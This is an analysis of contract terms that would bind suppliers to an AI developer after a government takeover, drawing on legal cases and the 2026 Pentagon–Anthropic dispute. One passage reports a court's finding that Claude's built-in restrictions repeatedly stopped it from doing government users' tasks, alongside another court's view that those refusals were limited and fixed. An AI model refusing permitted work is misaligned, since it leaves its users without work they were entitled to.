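The supplier gets better terms here than under the ban on takeover-based exit, because the developer never bought the extra twelve months. The state would therefore pay the market price for them instead of the old price. That covers what the supplier could have earned from another customer, but not the harm to its own research if it needed the chips itself. An independent expert would have to set the price, since each large cluster is different.

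A developer might do better to negotiate a longer notice period from the start, such as 12 months for the supplier and 90 days for itself. It would probably pay more for this every month, whereas the delayed notice costs nothing unless a takeover happens.

### One weekend, three contracts

Suppose that at 6 p.m. on Friday 7 May 2027 a government transfers an imaginary American developer's whole business to a new state-owned company. Each of the developer's three important contracts forbids transfer without consent. The sums come from Anthropic's disclosures, but the takeover and the supplier's behaviour are invented.

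The developer's non-cancelable cloud contract commits it to spend at least $110 billion over the ten years to April 2036, an average of about $917 million a month. At that rate, about $99 billion remains after one year.

Without the terms, the contract stays with the old company, which no longer has any business. The new company has no right to the servers, and the supplier may be able to suspend the account on Saturday. The supplier probably would not, because the old company could never pay the remaining $99 billion. But it could demand a higher price for its consent, and a 10% increase would cost the state about $9.9 billion over the rest of the contract.

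With these terms in place, the contract moves to the new company at 6 p.m. at the old price. After verifying the notice, the supplier has until late evening to put the accounts under the new manager. The state also takes on the $99 billion, even if its aim was to slow the developer down.

**A deal with 90 days' notice.** The developer pays $3.1 billion a month for Nvidia chips, and the initial fixed period has ended.

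Without the terms, the supplier could refuse to deal with the new company. If it instead kept the servers on for the time being and sent its notice on Monday 10 May, service would end on 8 August. Service would end the same day if the contract contained the ban on takeover-based exit and the transfer term but not the rule on unexplained notices.

Under the full terms, the notice takes effect on 7 May 2028. If the market price is 20% higher, the state pays an extra $620 million a month from August, or about $5.6 billion over nine months.

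**A non-assignable licence.** The developer uses another company's software to divide training runs among thousands of chips.

Without the terms, the new company infringes the owner's copyright from Friday evening. In the United States, the owner could probably claim only money from the government, but the owner could stop updates and let the licence key expire. It could also ask a court in Ireland to stop the software from running in a data centre there.

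Under the terms, the licence moves with the business, and the owner must keep providing support. The old company may use the software until it has handed everything over.

If the government had bought the developer's shares instead, the cloud deal and the licence would probably have stayed in force, unless either had a change-of-control clause. The supplier with the 90-day right could still have left on 8 August.

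### How much money to set aside

If a supplier will not accept the terms, the developer can set money aside to pay that supplier, as banks do. The Single Resolution Board's minimum, six months of fees, would be a very large sum for a leading AI developer.

At the $1.25 billion a month that Bloomberg reported in May 2026, the SpaceX service would cost about $3.75 billion for 90 days and $7.5 billion for six months. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on all its computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so six months of the SpaceX service would cost 84% as much.

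The May figure is out of date because the monthly cost rises to about $3.1 billion at full delivery. The table compares these rates with Anthropic's wider bills. It treats 90 days as three months and spreads yearly sums evenly across the year.

| Basis | Per month | 90 days | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, rate reported in May 2026 | $1.25 billion | $3.75 billion | $7.5 billion |
| SpaceX, at full delivery | $3.1 billion | $9.3 billion | $18.6 billion |
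| All computing, first half of 2026 | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $8.95 billion |
| All commitments due in the year to September 2027 | $5.9 billion | $17.7 billion | $35.4 billion |
| Five largest computing deals, once delivered | $8.6 billion | $25.8 billion | $51.5 billion |

The last row uses Tom's Hardware's estimate that these five deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average. Past spending is a poor guide to future payments because Anthropic pays for most capacity only as suppliers deliver it, and much of what it has ordered has not yet arrived. Its spending was already rising, with $5.6 billion of the $8.95 billion falling in the second quarter. A reserve based on the first half of 2026 would cover about six weeks of the payments due in the year to September 2027.

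On paper, Anthropic could afford a large reserve. It had $146.6 billion of liquidity on 30 September, according to UA.News, and IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that the November share sale raised about another $81.3 billion. Six months of commitments would take roughly a quarter of the September figure. But that figure includes bank credit lines, which lenders might be able to cancel after a change of control, and the company needs the rest to pay for growth. A smaller developer could not set aside half a year of computing costs without cutting back its research.

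A reserve that covers only the cost of keeping the models available to customers would be too small. That cost was at most 27% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, but under take-or-pay contracts the bill does not shrink when the developer stops training new models. If the state paid only a quarter of it, suppliers would gain an ordinary right to terminate for non-payment.

For a state takeover, a 90-day reserve is probably a better target than a six-month one. A failing bank's reserve has to last through a long restructuring, but a healthy developer still has its own revenue and government support, so its reserve mainly has to cover the weeks before public money arrives. That wait could be difficult in the United States, where officials generally cannot commit money that Congress has not appropriated. Covering 90 days of the commitments above would take $17.7 billion.

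A trustee should hold the money and pay only the named suppliers, so that neither the outgoing nor the new managers can spend it on anything else. The new controller would refill the account each month, because no reserve could cover the full transition period. The SpaceX service alone would cost $74.4 billion over 24 months. A supplier that wanted to leave for reasons other than payment could still do so unless it had also promised to stay.

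### Four ways to bring the terms in

Developers could ask for these terms today, but they have little reason to pay for protection against a takeover their managers may not want to succeed. A government that wants these terms would have to require or encourage them.

| Route | Whom it binds directly | Existing contracts | Foreign suppliers | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Suppliers within the country | Yes, if lawmakers choose | Only through local subsidiaries | Legislature must act |
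| Condition on licences or public contracts | Developers that want them | Only if the condition demands amendments | Yes, through the contract | Developer can decline |
| Duty on developers | Every developer covered | Yes, after a deadline | Yes, through the contract | Suppliers may refuse |
| Industry protocol | Firms that sign | Yes, once both sides sign | Yes, if they sign | Suppliers gain little |

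#### Statute

A statute is the only route that doesn't need the contracting parties' agreement. It could apply the ban on ending a contract because of a takeover, and the delay on termination notices that give no reason, to every contract at once. It could also protect a supplier from claims by other customers. Britain passed its steel law in a day, but only after supplies were at risk, and a law written in a weekend is unlikely to contain careful safeguards for suppliers. Since a foreign court may ignore the statute, developers would still need the recognition term in contracts with suppliers abroad.

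#### A condition on licences or public contracts

A government can ask for continuity terms when a developer wants something from it. The UK government's *Resolution planning guidance note* (2021) tells public bodies to require resolution planning information and an insolvency continuity plan in new critical service contracts, and in other outsourcing contracts worth more than £10 million a year. A similar clause in a defence ministry's contract with an AI developer could require the developer to obtain the draft terms from its main cloud suppliers.

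Licences give the government more power, because a developer may be unable to do business without one. The Commerce Department could presumably have asked Anthropic for continuity terms when it withdrew its export controls in June 2026. But such a condition applies only to developers that need the licence or contract, and officials could set different terms for each company. A developer that expected a takeover might also prefer to do without the public contract.

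#### A duty on developers

A regulator could forbid developers to buy critical services under contracts that lack terms keeping them in force after a takeover, as regulators did for banks. The rule would bind foreign suppliers through those contracts. It can also lead suppliers to change their standard terms, as Google Cloud did in response to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act.

A cloud supplier with plenty of other customers could refuse the required terms, and the developer would then have to break the rule or lose its servers. The regulator could soften the requirement with the same fallbacks that the Single Resolution Board allows banks. That would keep the developer running but let the most powerful suppliers reject the terms.

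#### An industry protocol

A protocol would let developers and suppliers adopt the same text with one signature each. But cloud suppliers would have little reason to sign first, like the funds that stayed out of ISDA's protocols until regulators acted. Suppliers might sign voluntarily if a government offered something in return, such as a promise to pay old bills in full or protection from other customers' claims.

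The most promising approach is probably to combine the routes, with a statute for domestic suppliers, a duty on developers to obtain the same terms from foreign suppliers, and a protocol as the standard text. Regulators built a similar arrangement for derivatives.

Whichever route a government chose would have to cover existing contracts. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, and Tom's Hardware counts about $245 billion in new minimums since then, including leases. Many of these contracts run to 2033 or beyond. A rule that applied only to new contracts would leave most of that computing capacity on its current terms into the next decade, so the government would need to set a deadline for amending existing contracts, as the EU did for banks' technology contracts.

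## Arguments for and against overriding suppliers' rights

Being able to draft terms that hold suppliers in place does not show that a government should use them. The case for planning overrides in advance rests on four claims:

- A takeover fails if the developer's suppliers leave.
- Some suppliers would leave.
- The cost of making them stay is acceptable.
- A government should have the power to make them stay.

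The first three are mainly questions of fact and law. The last depends on how far people should trust a government that controls an AI developer, and both sides have new evidence from a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

### Whether a takeover needs the suppliers

A government that takes over an AI developer might not want the developer's model to run. If officials thought the model was dangerous, they might only want to guard the weights and keep the engineers who understand them on hand. A cloud provider that cut off the model's servers would then be helping the government, while a full override of suppliers' rights would leave the government paying for capacity it did not want.

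*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government holding a model's weights does not depend on the company that made the model. Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon partly supports this. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. But the Pentagon obtained those models through Anthropic's partner platforms, so it still depended on whoever owned the servers. A government could probably run a fixed model for its own officials on computers it already owned, but it could not serve the developer's customers or train a successor that way.

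A government that wanted to halt a system would still need the cloud provider's help for a while. The provider might hold backup copies of the weights in several places, and officials would want it to freeze the accounts, preserve the logs and confirm where every copy was. Investigators would probably have to run the system again under controlled conditions to find out why it had misbehaved. These tasks justify a few weeks of access to accounts and data, but not 24 months of service.

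The claim is therefore strongest for a government that wants to keep the system available or develop it further. But serving customers accounts for only a minority of Anthropic's computing bill, so a government that did not plan to train new models could end its contracts with many of the company's suppliers if the terms allowed it.

### Whether suppliers would leave

A supplier with a take-or-pay contract has a strong financial reason to stay. British Steel's Swedish and commodity-trading suppliers needed only a customer that would pay. If cloud companies think the same way, none of them would leave after a takeover, and an override would be unnecessary.

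Cloud companies have concerns that prompt payment would not remove. The largest companies compete with the developers they host and also own shares in them. A provider might fear lawsuits from people harmed by the government's use of the model. Its foreign customers might not want their data in the same buildings as a state's AI project, especially if officials could enter those buildings.

Anthropic's conduct as a Pentagon supplier shows that a technology company can value something above a contract. It risked losing an agreement worth up to $200 million rather than drop two limits on how the military could use its models. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The agreement was also small compared with Anthropic's cloud commitments, so a cloud company would give up far more by refusing.

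Most suppliers would probably stay, and some would use their right to leave as leverage for a higher price. An override would stop that bargaining with little harm to the suppliers' legitimate interests. It would most affect the few that would rather lose the money than serve the new controller, and some of those would have serious reasons. Evidence that suppliers would leave therefore strengthens the practical case for an override but also makes one harder to justify.

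### What a government would owe suppliers

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Contract rights can count as property, but courts distinguish between taking a contract and making it worthless.

In *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923), Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate from Allegheny Steel at less than the market price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned Allegheny's entire output of steel plate for the year and told it not to fill Omnia's order. Omnia lost its expected profit and sued. The Supreme Court wrote that "frustration and appropriation are essentially different things" and refused compensation because the government had taken the steel and not the contract.

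The result was different in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951). In 1943 the government took possession of most American coal mines to prevent a strike, and it held Pewee's for more than five months. The company's managers kept running the mine, but as the government's agents. The Court held that this was a taking. Four of the five justices in the majority would have made the government bear the mine's operating losses as any owner would. The fifth, Stanley Reed, would have limited compensation to losses caused by the government's own decisions. The award was only about $2,200, the cost of a wage change that a federal board had ordered.

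An override falls between these cases. The supplier keeps its data centre and is paid, but it loses the right to end the contract. In 2003 the federal appeals court that hears most claims for money against the government found a taking in a comparable situation, where Congress had cancelled apartment owners' right to repay their mortgages early and so leave a low-rent housing programme. In a later ruling on the same programme, the court required trial judges to compare the owners' loss with the value of the whole property, which makes such claims harder to win.

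The duration of an override also matters. In *Yee v. Escondido* (1992) the Supreme Court allowed a city to limit the rents that mobile-home park owners could charge. It added that a law forcing an owner to rent, or barring the owner from ever ending a tenancy, would present a different case.

Suppose a cloud company rents out a cluster for $100 million a month under a contract it can end on 90 days' notice. The market price rises to $120 million, and a new law requires the company to keep supplying the cluster for 12 months at the old price. It loses $240 million, about 17% of what it could have earned.

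- If a court treats the law as ordinary regulation, the company bears the loss itself. This seems the most likely outcome, since it keeps most of the value.
- If a court follows the apartment owners' case, the government owes up to $240 million.
- If officials take over the data centre and run it, *Pewee* applies, and the government owes a fair rent and perhaps any operating losses.
- If the company had promised the cluster to another customer from the end of the notice period, that customer would be in Omnia's position and would probably get nothing from the government.

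The draft terms avoid most of this uncertainty by paying the market price whenever they delay a notice that gives no reason.

*Omnia* also gives large suppliers a reason to want such terms. Suppose a government moved a developer's weights and staff to a new company but left its cloud contract behind. The old company would owe the supplier tens of billions of dollars and have no business. If the supplier sued the government, a court could rely on *Omnia* to hold that officials had only frustrated the contract. Under the draft terms, the new company would have to take over the minimum purchase commitments.

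Even if suppliers are compensated, whoever orders the override needs the legal authority to do so. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he had no power to do so. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. Justice William Douglas added that a seizure creates a duty to pay, and only Congress can provide the money.

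A president therefore could not safely create an override by executive order, and the same is true of the AI model licensing that Mark and Scher discuss. Writing the override into contracts avoids much of the problem, because a supplier that agreed to it in advance would find it hard to argue that the government had seized its rights.

#### The price of agreeing in advance

Suppliers could charge for giving up the right to leave. In the example above, if there were a 5% chance of a takeover during five years of service, the expected loss would be 5% of $240 million, or $12 million, which is 0.2% of the $6 billion in rent. A supplier that cared only about money should accept a small premium, or none if the contract promised it the market price.

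A supplier worried about liability or misuse would charge more, and might refuse at any price. It could also offer shorter contracts, or prefer customers that governments are unlikely to take over. Smaller developers would suffer most, because they have less to offer in return. The effect is probably modest if every developer must ask for the same terms, but could be large for a developer that asks alone.

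### Whether a government should have this power

A government that takes over a developer also gains control of the developer's rules on how people may use its models. A cloud provider's policy could then be one of the few remaining limits on their use that the government did not write. The 2026 dispute shows what can happen when a government and a supplier disagree about such limits.

#### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

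The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms always barred two military uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

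On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant to keep government systems free of products that an enemy might sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California later observed that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

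Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are military contractors, so a literal reading would have forced them to stop renting servers to Anthropic. Lin found that no statute gave Hegseth this power. The government had tried to drive away a developer's suppliers, even though it might one day want to hold such suppliers in place.

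Hegseth also said that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while it found a replacement. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. Neither used the Defense Production Act, with its rules on price and its protection from lawsuits.

#### Two rulings and a request for a third

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

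In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The law at issue covers sabotage by "an adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The government gave its reasons in a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth made their announcements. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and she rejected an argument based on *Youngstown* that Trump had exceeded his powers by telling agencies to stop using Claude.

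On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas relied on a 2018 law that covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that manipulation under this law does not require malice, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed, because its built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users and a disagreement had arisen about its use in a military operation abroad.

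The two courts interpreted the same events differently. Lin found that the refusals came from a commercial version of Claude at a public health agency, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to the military operation.

Katsas and Lin also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Katsas pointed out that it had worked with Anthropic for years while the company campaigned for limits on AI, and that it acted only when the contract talks failed (quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Lin relied on Hegseth's public attack on Anthropic's "arrogance" and on an email from the Pentagon official whose memo called Anthropic hostile. The day after the formal designation, that official wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

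Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was apparently still pending in early December. Until the court decides, the 2018 law keeps Claude out of covered military work, while Lin's injunction blocks the wider measures.

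#### The case for the power

Defenders of the Pentagon argue that elected officials and those they appoint must make military decisions. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Amodei has also said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

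Defenders of overrides argue on practical grounds that armed forces need to know in advance whether a system will work. A Pentagon official testified that Anthropic had said the department would have to call in real time to get an exception to the limits. Lin treated this as an offer to be flexible, but a commander in the middle of an operation might well see it as a veto. The argument is stronger for servers, because a cloud provider that stopped service would stop every use of the model at once.

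Some supporters of government control worry about the technology itself. Mark and Scher argue that the state must act before advanced AI causes a disaster. Governments usually act afterward, as Congress did when it created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher propose government approval of new models and perhaps secrecy for some research, not state ownership. But if a government took over a developer to make it safer, suppliers could ruin the plan by leaving, whatever their motives.

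Refusal by private companies is also an unreliable check. A cloud company that competes with the developer may give ethical reasons for a commercial objection, and voters cannot remove its managers.

#### The case against the power

Critics can point to how officials used their existing powers. Lin found that they wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. An official who can force suppliers to stay could use that power in the same way, and a dispute over a secret takeover might never reach a court. Even if the D.C. Circuit was right about the motive, the Pentagon set a three-day deadline and threatened two opposite measures to get one contract term changed.

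In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk a national security label, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* likewise describes the ruling as a potential tool against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the ruling could reach a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a government for not paying its bills. If it could, officials would already have a way to pressure suppliers after a takeover. But the label only excludes a company from government work, so it would not keep a developer's servers running.

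An override also goes further than some of the Pentagon's supporters would. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticizes Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that a vendor's limits create, but accepts that a company may criticize the government "and decline its business". An override would prevent a supplier from declining, at least for a time.

A refusal does less good when the government can easily replace the supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal led to a public argument and two court rulings, but it did not stop the military from getting an AI model. Far fewer companies can supply a leading developer's computing capacity, so a refusal by one of them could stop a government from misusing a model, but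 it could also wreck a legitimate takeover. Suppliers' right to refuse is therefore most valuable when they are hard to replace, which is also when a government has the best reason to override it.

The dispute supports the critics more on how officials behave under pressure and the defenders more on the need to settle a supplier's limits before a crisis, but it is only one dispute under one administration. Neither side's evidence justifies an unrestricted override, though four safeguards would answer part of the critics' case.

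### Safeguards that answer part of the objections

#### A narrow trigger

The draft terms already impose the heavier duties, such as handing over accounts and accepting a new customer, only when a government controls the business or has transferred it. Those duties should also require a law that authorizes the takeover, and a written finding that losing the service would cause serious harm and that milder measures would not prevent it. A disagreement about contract terms should never be enough to trigger them.

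Written findings give suppliers only weak protection unless judges examine them closely. Both laws the Pentagon used require officials to find that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Lin saw nothing in the record to show which measures officials had considered, but the D.C. Circuit accepted the finding.

#### Quick court review

Lin provisionally blocked the designation within about a month, but her final ruling came exactly six months after Hegseth's announcement, when the six months of service he had announced would have ended. The D.C. Circuit took another month to rule. In April it had refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing while the case was pending, weighing a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing military technology during a war.

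A supplier bound by an override would need a quick way to challenge it. The law could require a judge to confirm the override notice within, say, 14 days, while the supplier kept the servers running and the government paid. The supplier should see the government's reasons at the start. Judge Lin thought Anthropic should have had a hearing before it lost its rights, but the D.C. Circuit accepted a later hearing because of the emergency. For a takeover, a hearing within days of the override is probably the best compromise, since advance notice could let the supplier or the outgoing managers act before the override took effect.

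#### A time limit

Courts can stop a government that compels supply for too long, but they act slowly. In May 2025 the US Energy Department issued a 90-day order keeping a Michigan coal plant open past its planned closure, then renewed it repeatedly. Goldberg (2026), in *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*, reports that the D.C. Circuit struck down an order for the plant and refused to reconsider on 4 December 2026, more than 18 months after the first order.

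The duty to keep supplying should therefore last no more than 24 months, and end sooner if the government gives up control. Only the legislature should be able to extend it. A time limit would also make the override easier to defend under *Yee*, because the supplier could eventually end the relationship.

#### The right to keep agreed limits on use

The draft's safeguard on use would preserve the kind of limit that Anthropic defended, and the government would know about it before taking control. The limits should be specific, because a ban on "harmful uses" would let the supplier decide case by case, which is what the Pentagon feared. Only limits at least six months old should count, to stop a supplier from writing new ones when it hears that a takeover is coming.

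Both sides would also need a way to settle disagreements without switching anything off. The supplier could take a disputed use to the judge who reviewed the notice, and that use would stop only if the judge agreed. This would give commanders more certainty than a phone call to the supplier, but a banned use could continue for some days.

An American administration like the current one would probably reject this safeguard. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term into all its contracts for AI services. Developers and cloud companies could still write the safeguard into their own contracts, but a later statute could remove it unless Congress chose to protect it.
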